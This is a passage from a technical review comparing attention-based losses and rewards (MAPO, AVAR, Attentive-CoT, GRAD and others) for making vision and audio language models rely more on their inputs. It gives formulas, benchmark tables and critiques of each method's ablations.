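| Training | Final attention mass | Training accuracy | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | not reported | 0.757 | 477.0 |
| Mask only ($\eta = 0$) | 0.025 | 0.790 | 433.7 |
| $\eta = 0.05$ | 0.132 | 0.778 | 472.5 |
| $\eta = 0.1$ | 0.360 | 0.768 | 525.0 |
| $\eta = 0.5$ | 0.329 | 0.742 | 541.7 |

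At a weight of 0.1, the loss raised attention to the source to 14 times its level with the mask alone, and most of the rise came in the first 150 to 200 steps. A weight of 0.5 produced slightly less attention than 0.1 did and pushed training accuracy below GRPO's.

One possible reason is the optimiser, Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size. Once the attention loss dominates the gradient, multiplying that loss by five hardly enlarges the steps, but it reduces the accuracy reward's influence on them. The difference between 0.360 and 0.329 could also be chance.

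The longer responses are harder to explain. The loss averages over tokens and measures position relative to response length, so it does not directly favour long answers. Its gradient also passes through the attention weights rather than the choice of words. Xiao and colleagues interpret the extra length as more sustained, better grounded reasoning, but they don't analyse the content of the added text.

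Benchmark scores improved much less than attention changed. With LoRA, adding the attention loss to the mask raised the four-benchmark average from 70.46% to 71.39%, with a gain on every benchmark. On average, the mask and the loss contributed about equally to MAPO's lead over GRPO. On MMAR, the mask had added only 0.46 points, while the loss added 1.37. Xiao and colleagues did not train a model with the loss alone, so it is unclear whether the loss would help as much without the mask.

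The part-of-speech gate also matters. Under full fine-tuning, removing it lowered the average from 73.25% to 72.39%, with standard deviations across three seeds of 0.09 and 0.22. The formula divides by the number of tokens that pass the gate, so removing it spreads the penalty over more tokens without changing its overall size much. Without the gate, MAPO still scored well above GRPO's 70.95%.

Training with the full MAPO method took 11.3% longer than with GRPO: 15.96 hours instead of 14.34 for 499 steps on 24 GPUs. The extra time goes to the text-only pass for the source-dependence scores and to extracting attention weights. Fast attention code normally avoids storing the full table of weights, but MAPO has to build it for the five target layers. Xiao and colleagues didn't time the two parts separately. Neither is needed after training, although longer responses still take longer to generate.

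### Does the loss act as a regulariser?

Xiao and colleagues present the drop in training accuracy as a benefit. They argue that the attention loss is a regulariser, which keeps the model from fitting its training set too closely and so improves results on new questions. On this view, the shortcuts they attribute to the mask-only model are a form of overfitting.

Some of the results fit this explanation. Going from the mask alone to a loss weight of 0.1 lowered training accuracy by 2.2 points, while adding the loss raised the benchmark average by 0.93. But going from GRPO to the mask alone raised both, so higher training accuracy is not in itself a sign of overfitting here.

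Another, simpler explanation is that the loss slows progress on the training questions by competing with the accuracy reward, and separately helps on new questions by making the model use the recording more. The gate ablation slightly favours this explanation, because if the loss just reduced overfitting in general, its effect shouldn't depend much on which words it is applied to.

A few more results would help separate the explanations. If the mask-only model overfits, its benchmark accuracy should peak and then decline during training, and limiting the fit in another way, such as with a stronger KL penalty or earlier stopping, should recover much of the gain. Benchmark scores for every weight in the sweep would show whether accuracy on new questions follows attention or the drop in training accuracy. Regularisation is a plausible explanation, but Xiao and colleagues haven't shown that it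 is the cause.

### Which attention pattern a loss rewards

Similar losses exist for images, in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce written solutions. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision*, developed Attention-Guided Visual Anchoring and Reflection (AVAR). It pairs a loss that raises attention to the image with one that lowers attention to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the input. For each head $h$ in layer $l$, let $\bar m_{\text{img}}$ and $\bar m_{\text{sys}}$ be the attention on each, averaged over the query tokens. Leaving out constants, the training loss is

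$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AVAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} - \frac{0.15}{LH}\sum_{l,h} \log \bar m_{\text{img}}^{(l,h)} + \frac{0.15}{LH}\sum_{l,h} \log \bar m_{\text{sys}}^{(l,h)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the written solution, $L$ the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads per layer.

*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Attentive-CoT. For each reasoning token, the method averages attention to the image over all heads and layers to get $\bar a_t$, then adds the mean of $-\log \bar a_t$ to the usual loss. A further term discourages the model from settling on an answer too early.

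These formulas look alike, but they differ in what they average before taking the logarithm. A logarithm heavily penalises values near zero, and averaging first can hide them. Take a layer with two heads and a response of two tokens. In each pattern below, the overall average attention to the source is 0.41. The numbers are the resulting penalties, leaving out extra weights and AVAR's system-prompt term:

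| Pattern of attention | MAPO | Attentive-CoT | AVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head at 0.80 throughout, the other at 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 2.07 |
| Both heads at 0.80 early and 0.02 late | 2.07 | 2.07 | 0.89 |
| Both heads at 0.41 throughout | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

MAPO favours a single specialised head, while AVAR penalises any head that neglects the image. However, if AVAR's query tokens are those of the response, its loss doesn't distinguish steady attention from attention that collapses halfway through, so it is poorly suited to preventing late-stage collapse even though it raises total attention. MAPO and Attentive-CoT both penalise that collapse.

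MAPO also differs in applying its penalty to the model's own responses, mainly the failed ones, whereas the other two apply theirs to solutions that other models wrote. A model can learn to attend to the image throughout a good solution and still attend to it less and less while writing a bad one of its own.

### AVAR

Luo and colleagues start from the Visual Attention Score, the ratio of attention to the image to attention to the system prompt. Across ten models with about 7 billion parameters, it correlated at 0.96 with average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The ten models include three pairs from the same developers and differ in much besides attention. The score averages over the tokens of the user's question, so it reflects attention while the model processes the question rather than while it reasons afterwards.

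Without any training, they then adjusted attention to amplify the image's contribution and reduce the system prompt's, which raised accuracy by 1–2%. It makes sense that models can work with less attention to the system prompt, since Gupta and colleagues could block the first input token, which receives heavy attention, without harm.

For the training data, Gemini 2.5 Pro described images in detail, one language model wrote reasoning from the descriptions, and another inserted phrases such as "look back at the triangle". This produced about 30,600 examples. After fine-tuning on them, Luo and colleagues ran GRPO on 17,900 questions with an added attention reward. These are average accuracies (%) over seven benchmarks as they added each part:

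| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 37.2 |
| New data | 51.0 | 43.2 |
| New data and attention losses | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| The above, then GRPO with attention reward | 56.1 | 46.7 |

The attention losses added 1.6 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama. Qwen improved on all seven benchmarks, but the training-free change achieved about the same gain. Luo and colleagues credit the losses with a 2.9-point gain on the vision-only version of MathVerse, but that gain is relative to the original model, and the losses account for 0.5 points of it. The researchers did not test the two losses separately, so the gain could come mainly from raising attention to the image or mainly from suppressing attention to the system prompt.

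Qwen's Visual Attention Score rose from 7.5 to 10.1 with the data, to 13.8 with the losses, and to 18.9 after GRPO. With equal weights, the two losses add up to the logarithm of each head's ratio of system attention to image attention, which is the same kind of ratio used in the score. So a higher score after adding the losses confirms that training worked as intended, but is not separate evidence of better vision.

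The last step brought the largest gain for Qwen, 3.5 points, but there is no GRPO run without the attention reward for comparison. Reinforcement learning usually improves accuracy and can raise attention to the image even without an attention reward. The attention reward changes a rollout's advantage rather than adding a loss on attention, so it affects attention indirectly, as a token weight does.

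The reward is also surprisingly large. A correct rollout gets 0.3 times its average ratio of image attention to system-prompt attention, and a wrong one gets none. If the ratio is near 13.8, this adds about 4.1, and two correct rollouts with ratios of 12 and 16 differ by 1.2. If a correct answer earns 1 point by itself, GRPO could distinguish correct rollouts from one another mostly by their attention.

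### Attentive-CoT

Sinha and colleagues designed their other term after finding that small models often give the correct answer a high probability before they have written any reasoning. For each position $t$ in the reasoning, $\pi_t$ is the probability that the next token is the first token of the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ans}}$ is that token's probability where the answer really begins. The term is the average of

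$$\log\left(1 + \frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{\text{ans}}}\right)$$

over the reasoning, in practice only its first half. If $\pi_{\text{ans}}$ is 0.9, a $\pi_t$ of 0.9 costs 0.69 and a $\pi_t$ of 0.09 costs only 0.10.

This term penalises a model for being about to write the answer, which is different from having settled on it. Sinha and colleagues' measure of early commitment is closer to testing whether the model has settled. At each step, they append "Therefore the answer is" and check the probability of the correct answer. This measure fell even when they used the term alone, so the effect of training did carry over to it. But committing early to a correct answer isn't necessarily a fault. A model that correctly reads a simple chart straight away would also appear to commit too early.

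Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on charts (ChartQA, 15,000 examples), simple rendered scenes (CLEVR, 10,000) and mixed visual questions (CV-Bench, 1,500). GPT-5 mini generated the step-by-step solutions used for training from the image, the question and the correct answer. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions, Attentive-CoT gained an average of 1.0 points on ChartQA, 3.8 on CLEVR and 2.6 on CV-Bench. They describe the ChartQA gains as about 2–3%, but only two of the six models gained that much and one lost 0.2 points. Gains were more consistent on two datasets not used for training, where every model improved, by an average of 2.5 points on one and 2.3 on the other.

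Their ablation covers one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on CLEVR. Visual dependence here is the average drop in the log-probability of the correct answer when a blank image replaces the real one:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Early commitment | Answer-to-reasoning attention | Visual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.2 | 0.897 | 0.386 | 0.41 |
| With commitment term | 84.7 | 0.686 | 0.314 | 0.42 |
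| With attention term | 85.6 | 0.752 | 0.244 | 0.43 |
| With both | 86.5 | 0.643 | 0.230 | 0.43 |

The attention term cut the ratio of image attention in the answer to image attention in the reasoning by more than a third. Visual dependence rose by only 0.02, no more than the variation between seeds that Sinha and colleagues report for their main results, and stayed below the model's 0.49 before any fine-tuning. The term still improved accuracy by 1.4 points, but apparently not by making this model's answers depend much more on the image.

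Other models changed more. On ChartQA, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the visual dependence of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 0.97 to 0.60, and Attentive-CoT reversed part of that drop, bringing it back up to 0.83.

Sinha and colleagues also took 500 questions that all the methods answered correctly and covered the part of the image needed for the answer. On CLEVR, confidence in the correct answer dropped by 59.9 points with Attentive-CoT and 28.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. On ChartQA, the drops were 44.2 and 15.6. This is stronger evidence of visual reliance than the attention figures, but it covers only the full method, so some of the drop may come from the commitment term. A model that has learned to delay its answer could have confidence that is easier to lower.

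### VGPO uses weights

VGPO has a component called Visual Attention Compensation, but it contains no attention loss. Wang, Xiong and colleagues only rescale the advantage:

$$\hat A_t^{\text{visual}} = \hat A\,(1 + \psi_t)(1 + \phi)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the token's compensated similarity score, rescaled to between 0 and 1 within the response, minus the response's average. The factor $\phi$ is computed the same way from each response's total score within its group. Any effect on attention is therefore indirect, through the policy loss.

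With about 39,000 training problems, DAPO averaged 62.2% over ten benchmarks. Adding $\psi_t$ alone raised the average to 64.6%, $\phi$ alone to 64.0%, and both to 65.3%. VGPO also beat DAPO on average with smaller training sets of 2,100 and 6,400 problems, and with models of 3 and 32 billion parameters. These gains are larger than those from adding MAPO's or AVAR's attention losses, but the models, tasks and baselines differ too much to rank the methods directly.

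VGPO's factor for whole responses may reflect length more than how related the response is to the image, because it sums the token scores instead of averaging them. A token whose vector is unrelated to the image still scores 0.5, so a response of 400 such tokens totals 200 and one of 300 totals 150. VGPO would then give longer responses larger advantages, positive or negative, even if their tokens are no more related to the image.

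The schedule of the late boost also had a suspiciously large effect. Replacing the gradual rise with a sudden step lowered the average to 63.1%, and an exponential rise gave 63.5%. Wang, Xiong and colleagues attribute the first result to instability and the second to too much emphasis on the final tokens. But if an adjustment as small as this boost can move the average by two points, differences of this size between training runs may partly be chance.

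## Losses and rewards that direct attention to particular evidence

A model can attend to an image and still miss the part that answers the question. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2025) tested two open vision-language models on counting how often a red line and a blue line cross. Even after ordinary fine-tuning on the task, patches that contained a crossing received less attention from the answer than the average patch did. A loss on total attention would not correct this, because it falls by the same amount whether the extra attention goes to crossings or to blank background.

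For a region $R$ of the source, let $\sigma_R$ be the share of the source's attention that falls on $R$. The attention mass on the region is then

$$m_R = m\,\sigma_R$$

A head that puts 0.30 of its attention on the image and 5% of that on the crossings gives the crossings 0.015 of its attention, less than the 0.05 they get from a head that puts only 0.10 on the image but half of that on the crossings. MAPO's loss raises $m$, the attention mass on the image. Most of the methods below raise $\sigma_R$, the share of that mass on region $R$, and leave $m$ free, so a model could satisfy them while hardly attending to the image.

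Attention to the right region affects answers. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (Ou, Wan et al., 2026) scaled down Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the region that held the answer in 100 questions about everyday photographs. The model got 14 right normally, 11 with half the attention, 10 with a tenth and 3 with none. Most of the drop came when the last tenth was removed, so the model seems to need some attention on the evidence, though perhaps not much. The sample is small, and the starting accuracy was low.

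### Marked regions

The most direct remedy is to label the evidence and train the model to attend to it. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki do this with a KL attention loss, KLAL. For layer $l$, let $Q_i^{(l)}$ be the attention from the last answer token to image patch $i$, averaged over heads and rescaled so that the patches add up to 1. Let $P$ be a target distribution concentrated on the labelled patches. The loss, which they add to the usual loss for predicting the answer, is

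$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KLAL}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i^{(l)}}$$

For drawn images, a program computes the labels from the geometry, such as the crossing points or the path between two nodes. For photographs, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki reuse existing annotations: a point at the centre of an object, or a box, of which they take the centre line. These are the accuracies (%) for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

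| Task | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With KLAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting line crossings | 47.6 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
| Deciding whether two nodes are connected | 49.6 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Pointing at objects in photographs | 16.8 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| Boxing a described object (RefCOCO) | 90.1 | 90.7 | 91.5 |

Both fine-tuned models learned from the same examples, so the difference between the last two columns is the effect of the loss. Some of the benefit also carried over to a new task, as models trained only to find a red cell in a drawn grid pointed correctly in 22.0% of photographs if they were trained with KLAL and 16.1% if they were not.

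KLAL has no effect on $m$ by design. It only redistributes attention within the image, which received just 2.3% of the last answer token's attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training, averaged over layers. KLAL also supervises only a single token of a short answer, so these results don't show what would happen during long reasoning.

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind What Matters for Reasoning*, use a looser target. Their method, Selective Probability Mass Concentration (sPMC), averages the raw attention scores from the answer tokens over a few chosen heads. With $\tilde Z_i$ for the average score of patch $i$, the loss is

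$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sPMC}} = -\log\frac{\sum_{i\in R}\exp(\tilde Z_i)}{\sum_i \exp(\tilde Z_i)}$$

The sPMC loss is $-\log\sigma_R$ for the averaged pattern, so it does not depend on how attention is spread within the region. If the region has four patches with attention 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the sPMC loss is 0, its minimum. A loss minimized by equal attention on all four patches would be 3.46, compared with its minimum of 1.39. The sPMC loss suits rough labels because the model can ignore patches that the mask includes by mistake.

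The masks come from SAM 3, a segmentation model that outlines whatever a short phrase describes. A language model extracts these phrases, such as "man wearing green shirt", from captions and reference answers. This produced 332,480 combinations of image, question and mask without manual labelling. A person and an AI model each checked 200 masks, and both judged at least 97.5% usable.

Deng and colleagues choose heads that give image tokens high raw scores and already place much of their image attention inside the masks. This left 69 of 448 heads in Qwen3-VL-2B (15.4%), 35 of 1,152 in Qwen3-VL-8B (3.0%) and 37 of 256 in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (14.5%). In Qwen3-VL-2B, the trainable matrices are in the first 14 layers and the chosen heads are in layers 17 to 27, so training can change those heads' attention only by changing what the earlier layers pass on to them.

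Across the three models and seven test sets, sPMC improved scores by an average of 3% over the models before any fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data made the models worse. On four benchmarks, the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 63.0% before training, 58.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 65.0% with sPMC, so most of the attention loss's effect was to offset damage from fine-tuning. In the chosen heads of this model, total attention to the image fell slightly while the share on the relevant region rose.

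Supervising all heads gave scores 6.24% lower on average than supervising the selected heads, and supervising random heads from the same late layers gave scores 3.9 points lower. Deng and colleagues also tried matching attention to the mask patch by patch, which reduced the four-benchmark average to 53.7%, well below ordinary fine-tuning. That loss is a cross-entropy, and it differs from the KL divergence that helped in the KLAL study only by a constant that depends on the target.

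The labels may explain this. A crossing point is exactly the evidence the question needs, whereas a segmentation mask can cover up to 60% of the image and include much that is irrelevant. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also trained and tested mostly on the same narrow task, where harm to a model's other abilities matters little, while Deng and colleagues tested on benchmarks they hadn't trained for. Deng and colleagues also show that concentrating attention can make a model miss weaker clues. In one example, their tuned model overlooked a blurred pet bed in the background.

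*Faithful-MR1* (2026) moves the supervision to a point before the reasoning starts. The prompt asks the model to gather the relevant visual cues into a special focus token. If $s$ is that token's attention mass on the patches inside the labelled boxes, the loss for each head is

$$-\tau\log s - (1-\tau)\log(1-s)$$

with $\tau = 0.8$, averaged over the heads of the last four layers. It is 1.33 at a mass of 0.2, reaches its minimum of 0.50 at 0.8, and rises again to 0.93 at 0.99. Unlike MAPO's logarithm, this loss stops pulling once attention reaches the target. As written, it also uses the actual mass on the region rather than a share of image attention, so it raises $m$ and $\sigma_R$ together, though only for one token.

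Later tokens can attend to the focus token instead of the image. This might keep visual information available throughout the reasoning, but attention to the focus token would count as attention to text, so low attention mass on the image would be weaker evidence that such a model ignores visual information.

Gemini 3 Flash drew the boxes after seeing the image, the question and the correct answer. The training set has 6,000 examples for supervised training and 13,200 for the reinforcement learning that follows. On seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 47.9% after plain GRPO and 48.6% when supervised training on the new examples came first. Adding the focus token and its loss to the supervised stage raised the average to 49.2%, a gain of only 0.6 points.

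Boxes also have limits as labels. *Attend to Evidence* (2026), which also trains with boxes, notes that they work better for evidence in one or a few places than for cues such as style or emotion, which can spread over a whole image. Emotion in a voice is similarly hard to mark. The obvious label for a recording would be a stretch of time, but if the hoofbeats and the rumble in the wagon recording overlap, the same source tokens carry both, so a time label couldn't separate them.

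### Rewards for looking at the evidence

The second stage of *Faithful-MR1* rewards attention during the reasoning. After sampling a response, the method scores each token by KL divergence, much as VPPO does, but hides only the labelled regions. It treats the highest-scoring tokens as dependent on the evidence and compares how much attention they and the remaining tokens give to the image:

$$g = \frac{a_{\text{dependent}}}{a_{\text{other}} + \epsilon}$$

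A response earns the attention reward if $g$ exceeds 2 and its answer is correct. *Faithful-MR1* computes separate advantages for accuracy and attention, then adds them, weighting attention by 0.3 for the larger model.

This reward depends more on when a response attends to the image than on where in the image. The boxes determine which tokens count as dependent, but $g$ includes attention to any part of the image. Because $g$ is a ratio, a response can also qualify by attending less to the image at other tokens. For example, if the attention mass at dependent tokens stays at 0.10, lowering the mass at other tokens from 0.06 to 0.04 raises $g$ from 1.67, which fails, to 2.5, which passes.

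Adding the reward raised the seven-benchmark average from 49.2% to 51.3%, a much larger gain than the focus loss gave. The reward affects training only indirectly, through the advantage, as token weights do. This suggests that an indirect signal can beat a direct loss, at least when the direct loss covers a single token. A control that applied the same reward to randomly chosen tokens would show whether the gain came from the choice of tokens.

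Too much weight on either the focus loss or the attention reward reduced robustness. *Faithful-MR1* tested a 3-billion-parameter model on ten visual variants of each mathematics problem, and measured robustness as the share of problems solved in all ten variants divided by average accuracy. A weight of 0.1 on the focus loss raised robustness by 3.3 points, and the same weight on the attention reward raised it by 1.6. A weight of 0.3 on the focus loss or 1 on the attention reward brought robustness below its level with no such signal.

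*Faithful-MR1* attributes its gains to reasoning that makes more use of what the model sees. Gemini 3 Flash judged 788 responses to diagram problems, checking which of the necessary visual facts each response stated correctly and which of those the derivation used. The share of correctly stated facts that were used rose from 63.3% before training to 66.7% after, but the share of necessary facts stated correctly fell from 65.2% to 61.3%. Multiplying the two gives the share of necessary facts that were both stated correctly and used, which was 41.3% before training and 40.9% after. Accuracy still rose from 26.5% to 45.1%, so something else must account for most of the improvement.

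Ou and colleagues reward attention to the labelled region itself. Let $a$ be the average attention on a patch of the region and $v$ the average on a patch of the whole image. The reward is

$$r_v = \tanh\!\left(\log\frac{a+\varepsilon}{v+\varepsilon}\right)$$

It is 0 when the region gets attention in proportion to its number of patches, 0.6 when it gets twice that, and −0.6 when it gets half. Ou and colleagues compute it in the last layer, using only the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy. The labels are boxes around the objects that the questions and answers refer to, in about 20,000 examples of photographs and charts.

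Their standard reward contains only this term and a check of the format, with no credit for a correct answer. They compared it with other rewards on nine benchmarks. These are the average accuracies (%), and every trained version includes the format check:

| Reward | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.64 | 50.49 |
| Accuracy only | 60.92 | 53.32 |
| Attention only, all tokens | 60.51 | 52.72 |
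| Attention only, high-entropy tokens | 63.96 | 53.77 |
| Accuracy and attention | 64.27 | 54.10 |

Surprisingly, a model can improve this much without any reward for correct answers. Ou and colleagues conclude that their models could already reason well and mainly lacked visual focus. The attention reward may also help because it provides a signal more often. When all the rollouts for a question are correct, an accuracy reward provides no signal, but the rollouts' attention scores still differ. This could happen often on easy questions about photographs.

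The advantage over the accuracy reward depends on the choice of tokens, since rewarding attention at all tokens did worse than rewarding accuracy in both models. For InternVL, the advantage was only 0.45 points. Ou and colleagues' main results give 65.70% for the Qwen model, a figure that matches neither attention version in this comparison. The gap between 65.70% and 63.96% is larger than several of the differences in the table.

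This reward also affects attention only indirectly. It makes responses more likely if the model attended to the labelled region while writing them, and the model can produce such responses by mentioning the object more often. The trained model did attend more to the labelled region throughout its responses, including near the end, and more to the image as a whole. This suggests that the reward might help with late-stage collapse, but Ou and colleagues limited responses to 110 tokens during training, which leaves little time for attention to decay.

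### Targets from the model's own rollouts

Labels cost effort, and someone or some model must decide what counts as evidence. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, instead use the attention patterns of the model's own rollouts. For each generated token, let $p^{\text{old}}_t$ be the attention over all earlier positions when the model sampled the response, and $p^{\theta}_t$ the attention now, both from the last layer. They add the term

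$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\hat A\; D_{\text{JS}}\big(p^{\theta}_t \,\|\, p^{\text{old}}_t\big)\right]$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. When the advantage is positive, training keeps attention close to the old pattern. When it is negative, training moves attention away from it. Yang and colleagues call this rule OPAD, a name that Li, Qu and colleagues reserve for a variant in which a small model copies the attention of a larger one.

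OPAD's weakness, as Yang and colleagues point out, is that a model may attend to the right evidence in a failed rollout. For example, it can read both sides of a triangle correctly and then make a mistake in the algebra. OPAD then pushes its attention away from the numbers it read correctly. MAPO's mask has the same problem of misplaced blame with accurate captions.

The formula has a further limitation. Li, Qu and colleagues derive the gradient of the divergence with respect to the current pattern, which for each position is

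$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2p^{\theta}}{p^{\theta}+p^{\text{old}}}$$

This is zero when the two patterns are equal, as they are at the first update after sampling. OPAD therefore has no effect until another part of training changes the attention. It then resists that change in good rollouts and amplifies it in bad ones, whatever the direction of the change. It can preserve a good attention pattern, but it cannot direct a failed rollout towards a better one.

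Yang and colleagues designed Group-Relative Attention Distillation (GRAD) to supply that direction. In each group of rollouts, GRAD picks the one with the highest reward and pulls the attention of the failed ones towards it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRAD}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal I} \max(-\hat A_i, 0)\; D_{\text{JS}}\big(\bar p_i \,\|\, \hat p\big)$$

Here $\mathcal I$ is the set of rollouts with a negative advantage, $\bar p_i$ is rollout $i$'s attention over the image tokens, averaged over its whole response, and $\hat p$ is the same average for the best rollout. GRAD needs no labels or extra rollouts.

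Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models of two sizes on about 47,000 questions. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks:

| Training | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 54.6 |
| GRPO | 46.5 | 57.0 |
| OPAD | 46.1 | 57.3 |
| VPPO | 47.3 | 57.5 |
| Vision-SR1 | 47.9 | 58.2 |
| GRAD | 49.4 | 59.5 |

GRAD beat GRPO by 2.9 and 2.5 points, and adding it to VPPO and Vision-SR1 improved the smaller model by 0.7 and 2.1 points, respectively. OPAD did about as well as GRPO, although Li, Qu and colleagues report consistent gains on images and video with their original method. The two versions may differ, because Yang and colleagues describe OPAD as acting only on visual attention, while the original also covers attention to text.

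The choice of target matters a good deal. When a random rollout replaced the best one, the smaller model's average fell to 45.5, below plain GRPO, and its MATH-Vision score was 13.5%, the same as before training. Yang and colleagues say they made this change after already dropping the restriction to image tokens. If so, the fair comparison is with the 47.9 they report for that first change, and using the best rollout adds 2.4 points rather than 3.9.

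All these results come from a single random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. The rows for the version without the restriction to image tokens and a version with a smaller weight on the loss also look wrong, because their scores are identical on five of the seven benchmarks, which is unlikely for separate training runs. The lead over GRPO at both model sizes is better evidence than any single ablation.

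Supervising more than the last layer made GRAD worse. The smaller model averaged 49.4 with the last layer only, 46.5 with the last four, 47.3 with the last eight and 44.3 with the last sixteen. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found the opposite with KLAL, which scored 70.2% on line crossings with all layers supervised, 65.4% with the last layer alone and 64.8% with the five most visual heads. The difference is again likely due to the quality of the target. KLAL's target is the exact location of a crossing, so applying it to every layer may do little damage. GRAD trains layers to match whatever one successful rollout attended to, so supervising more of them can spread that rollout's mistakes.

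A model can answer correctly even when its attention pattern is wrong. In the best rollout, it may have guessed, or relied on the language prior while attending to something irrelevant. GRAD's tie-breaking rule could make this worse. Its accuracy reward is either 0 or 1, so whenever several rollouts are correct, GRAD chooses the shortest, and a short answer may well be a guess.

GRAD also averages over the response, which discards timing. Because it rescales attention over the image tokens, it does not constrain $m$, and neither do KLAL and sPMC. GRAD may therefore teach a model which parts of the image to attend to without keeping its attention on the image during the answer comparison.

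*Attend to Evidence* introduces EASE, which applies targets based on labeled boxes to rollouts with high rewards, so a lucky guess no longer defines the target. EASE outperformed reinforcement learning with answer rewards alone in three vision-language models. But it, too, mainly supervises where attention falls within the image, and *Attend to Evidence* acknowledges that better-placed attention does not fully measure how much the answer depends on the image.

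## What trained models do on benchmarks and altered inputs

To test whether more attention to the source leads to better answers, Xiao and colleagues trained full MAPO in two stages, first on AVQA and then on about 29,000 questions on everyday sounds, speech, music and acoustic scenes. They trained a GRPO model on the same data for comparison. Both runs used full fine-tuning, which updates the model's own weights.

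### Benchmark scores

MAPO averaged 73.25% over the four audio benchmarks and GRPO averaged 70.95%. These are MAPO's scores (%) beside those of three other models:

| Model | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU | MMAU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking (starting model) | 75.00 | 66.90 | 76.30 | 62.63 | 70.21 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 76.50 | 70.80 | 77.76 | 61.84 | 71.73 |
| Audio-DeepThinker | 78.50 | 74.00 | 77.26 | not reported | – |
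| MAPO | 77.83 | 70.83 | 79.35 | 64.98 | 73.25 |

GRPO improved on the starting model by only 0.74 points, and MAPO by 3.04. GRPO averaged 70.94% after the first stage. The second stage added 0.01 points for GRPO and 1.37 for MAPO, so more than half of MAPO's final lead comes from that stage. Xiao and colleagues don't explain why GRPO stopped improving. If it stopped because its settings didn't suit the new data, tuning GRPO better would shrink the lead.

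The standard deviations across three seeds are small, but they may not reflect how much results would vary between training runs. Xiao and colleagues contrast the three-seed means with category scores from "a single evaluation", which suggests that they tested one trained model three times.

Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, which is from the same family as the starting model but tuned to answer briefly, scored 70.80% on MMAR without any of this training. MAPO raised the reasoning model's score by 3.9 points to 70.83%, about the same as Qwen3-Omni-Instruct's. The Instruct model's average was also higher than GRPO's. Audio-DeepThinker, from an overlapping team that also assembled the second-stage questions, reports 74.00% on MMAR, but MAPO scores higher on MMSU.

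MAPO's largest gain in any category was in MMAU-Pro's audio instruction following category, where the score rose from 62.07% to 95.40%. These percentages fit 54 and 83 correct answers out of 87, a difference of 29 questions. Judging from how the category scores combine, the category makes up about 1.6% of the benchmark and contributes roughly 0.5 points of the 2.7-point overall gain. The Instruct model already scored 89.66% on it. MAPO also rewards correct format, which could improve instruction following without improving the model's use of audio.

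The other categories changed less. On MMSU, scores rose by 4.0 points on reasoning questions and 2.2 on perception questions. Scores on speech questions rose by 5.1 points on MMAU but fell by 0.7 on MMAR. All these comparisons are with the starting model, so they include any change that ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced.

### Silent, mismatched and missing recordings

A model can gain on a benchmark by reasoning or guessing better, without using the recording any more than before. Xiao and colleagues therefore gave MAPO and the GRPO model the same questions with the real recording and with three replacements: complete silence, a recording of the same length from another question, and text only. They used four sets of 200 questions. Two were random samples of MMAU and MMSU. The other two, which they call audio-essential, contained questions that the base model got wrong without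 audio. These are the accuracies (%), with MAPO first and GRPO second:

| Questions | Real recording | Silence | Mismatched | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU, random | 71.5 / 70.0 | 45.5 / 46.0 | 41.0 / 43.5 | 47.0 / 52.0 |
| MMAU, audio-essential | 67.0 / 60.0 | 17.0 / 21.0 | 27.0 / 30.0 | 12.0 / 20.0 |
| MMSU, random | 68.0 / 60.0 | 36.0 / 37.5 | 35.5 / 34.5 | 35.5 / 37.0 |
| MMSU, audio-essential | 47.0 / 44.0 | 25.0 / 26.0 | 23.0 / 23.0 | 5.0 / 9.0 |

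Both models can answer many of the random questions without the audio. If every MMAU question has four options, chance accuracy is 25%, and on text alone MAPO kept about 47% of its above-chance accuracy, while GRPO kept 60%.

To compare the models, Xiao and colleagues calculate how much more accuracy MAPO loses than GRPO under each alteration $c$:

$$D_c = \big(A^{\text{MAPO}}_{\text{clean}} - A^{\text{MAPO}}_{c}\big) - \big(A^{\text{GRPO}}_{\text{clean}} - A^{\text{GRPO}}_{c}\big)$$

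Here $A$ is accuracy and "clean" means the real recording. All twelve differences are positive, from 2.0 to 15.0 points. Rearranging the terms shows where they come from:

$$D_c = \underbrace{\big(A^{\text{MAPO}}_{\text{clean}} - A^{\text{GRPO}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}_{\text{lead with the real recording}} + \underbrace{\big(A^{\text{GRPO}}_{c} - A^{\text{MAPO}}_{c}\big)}_{\text{shortfall with the altered one}}$$

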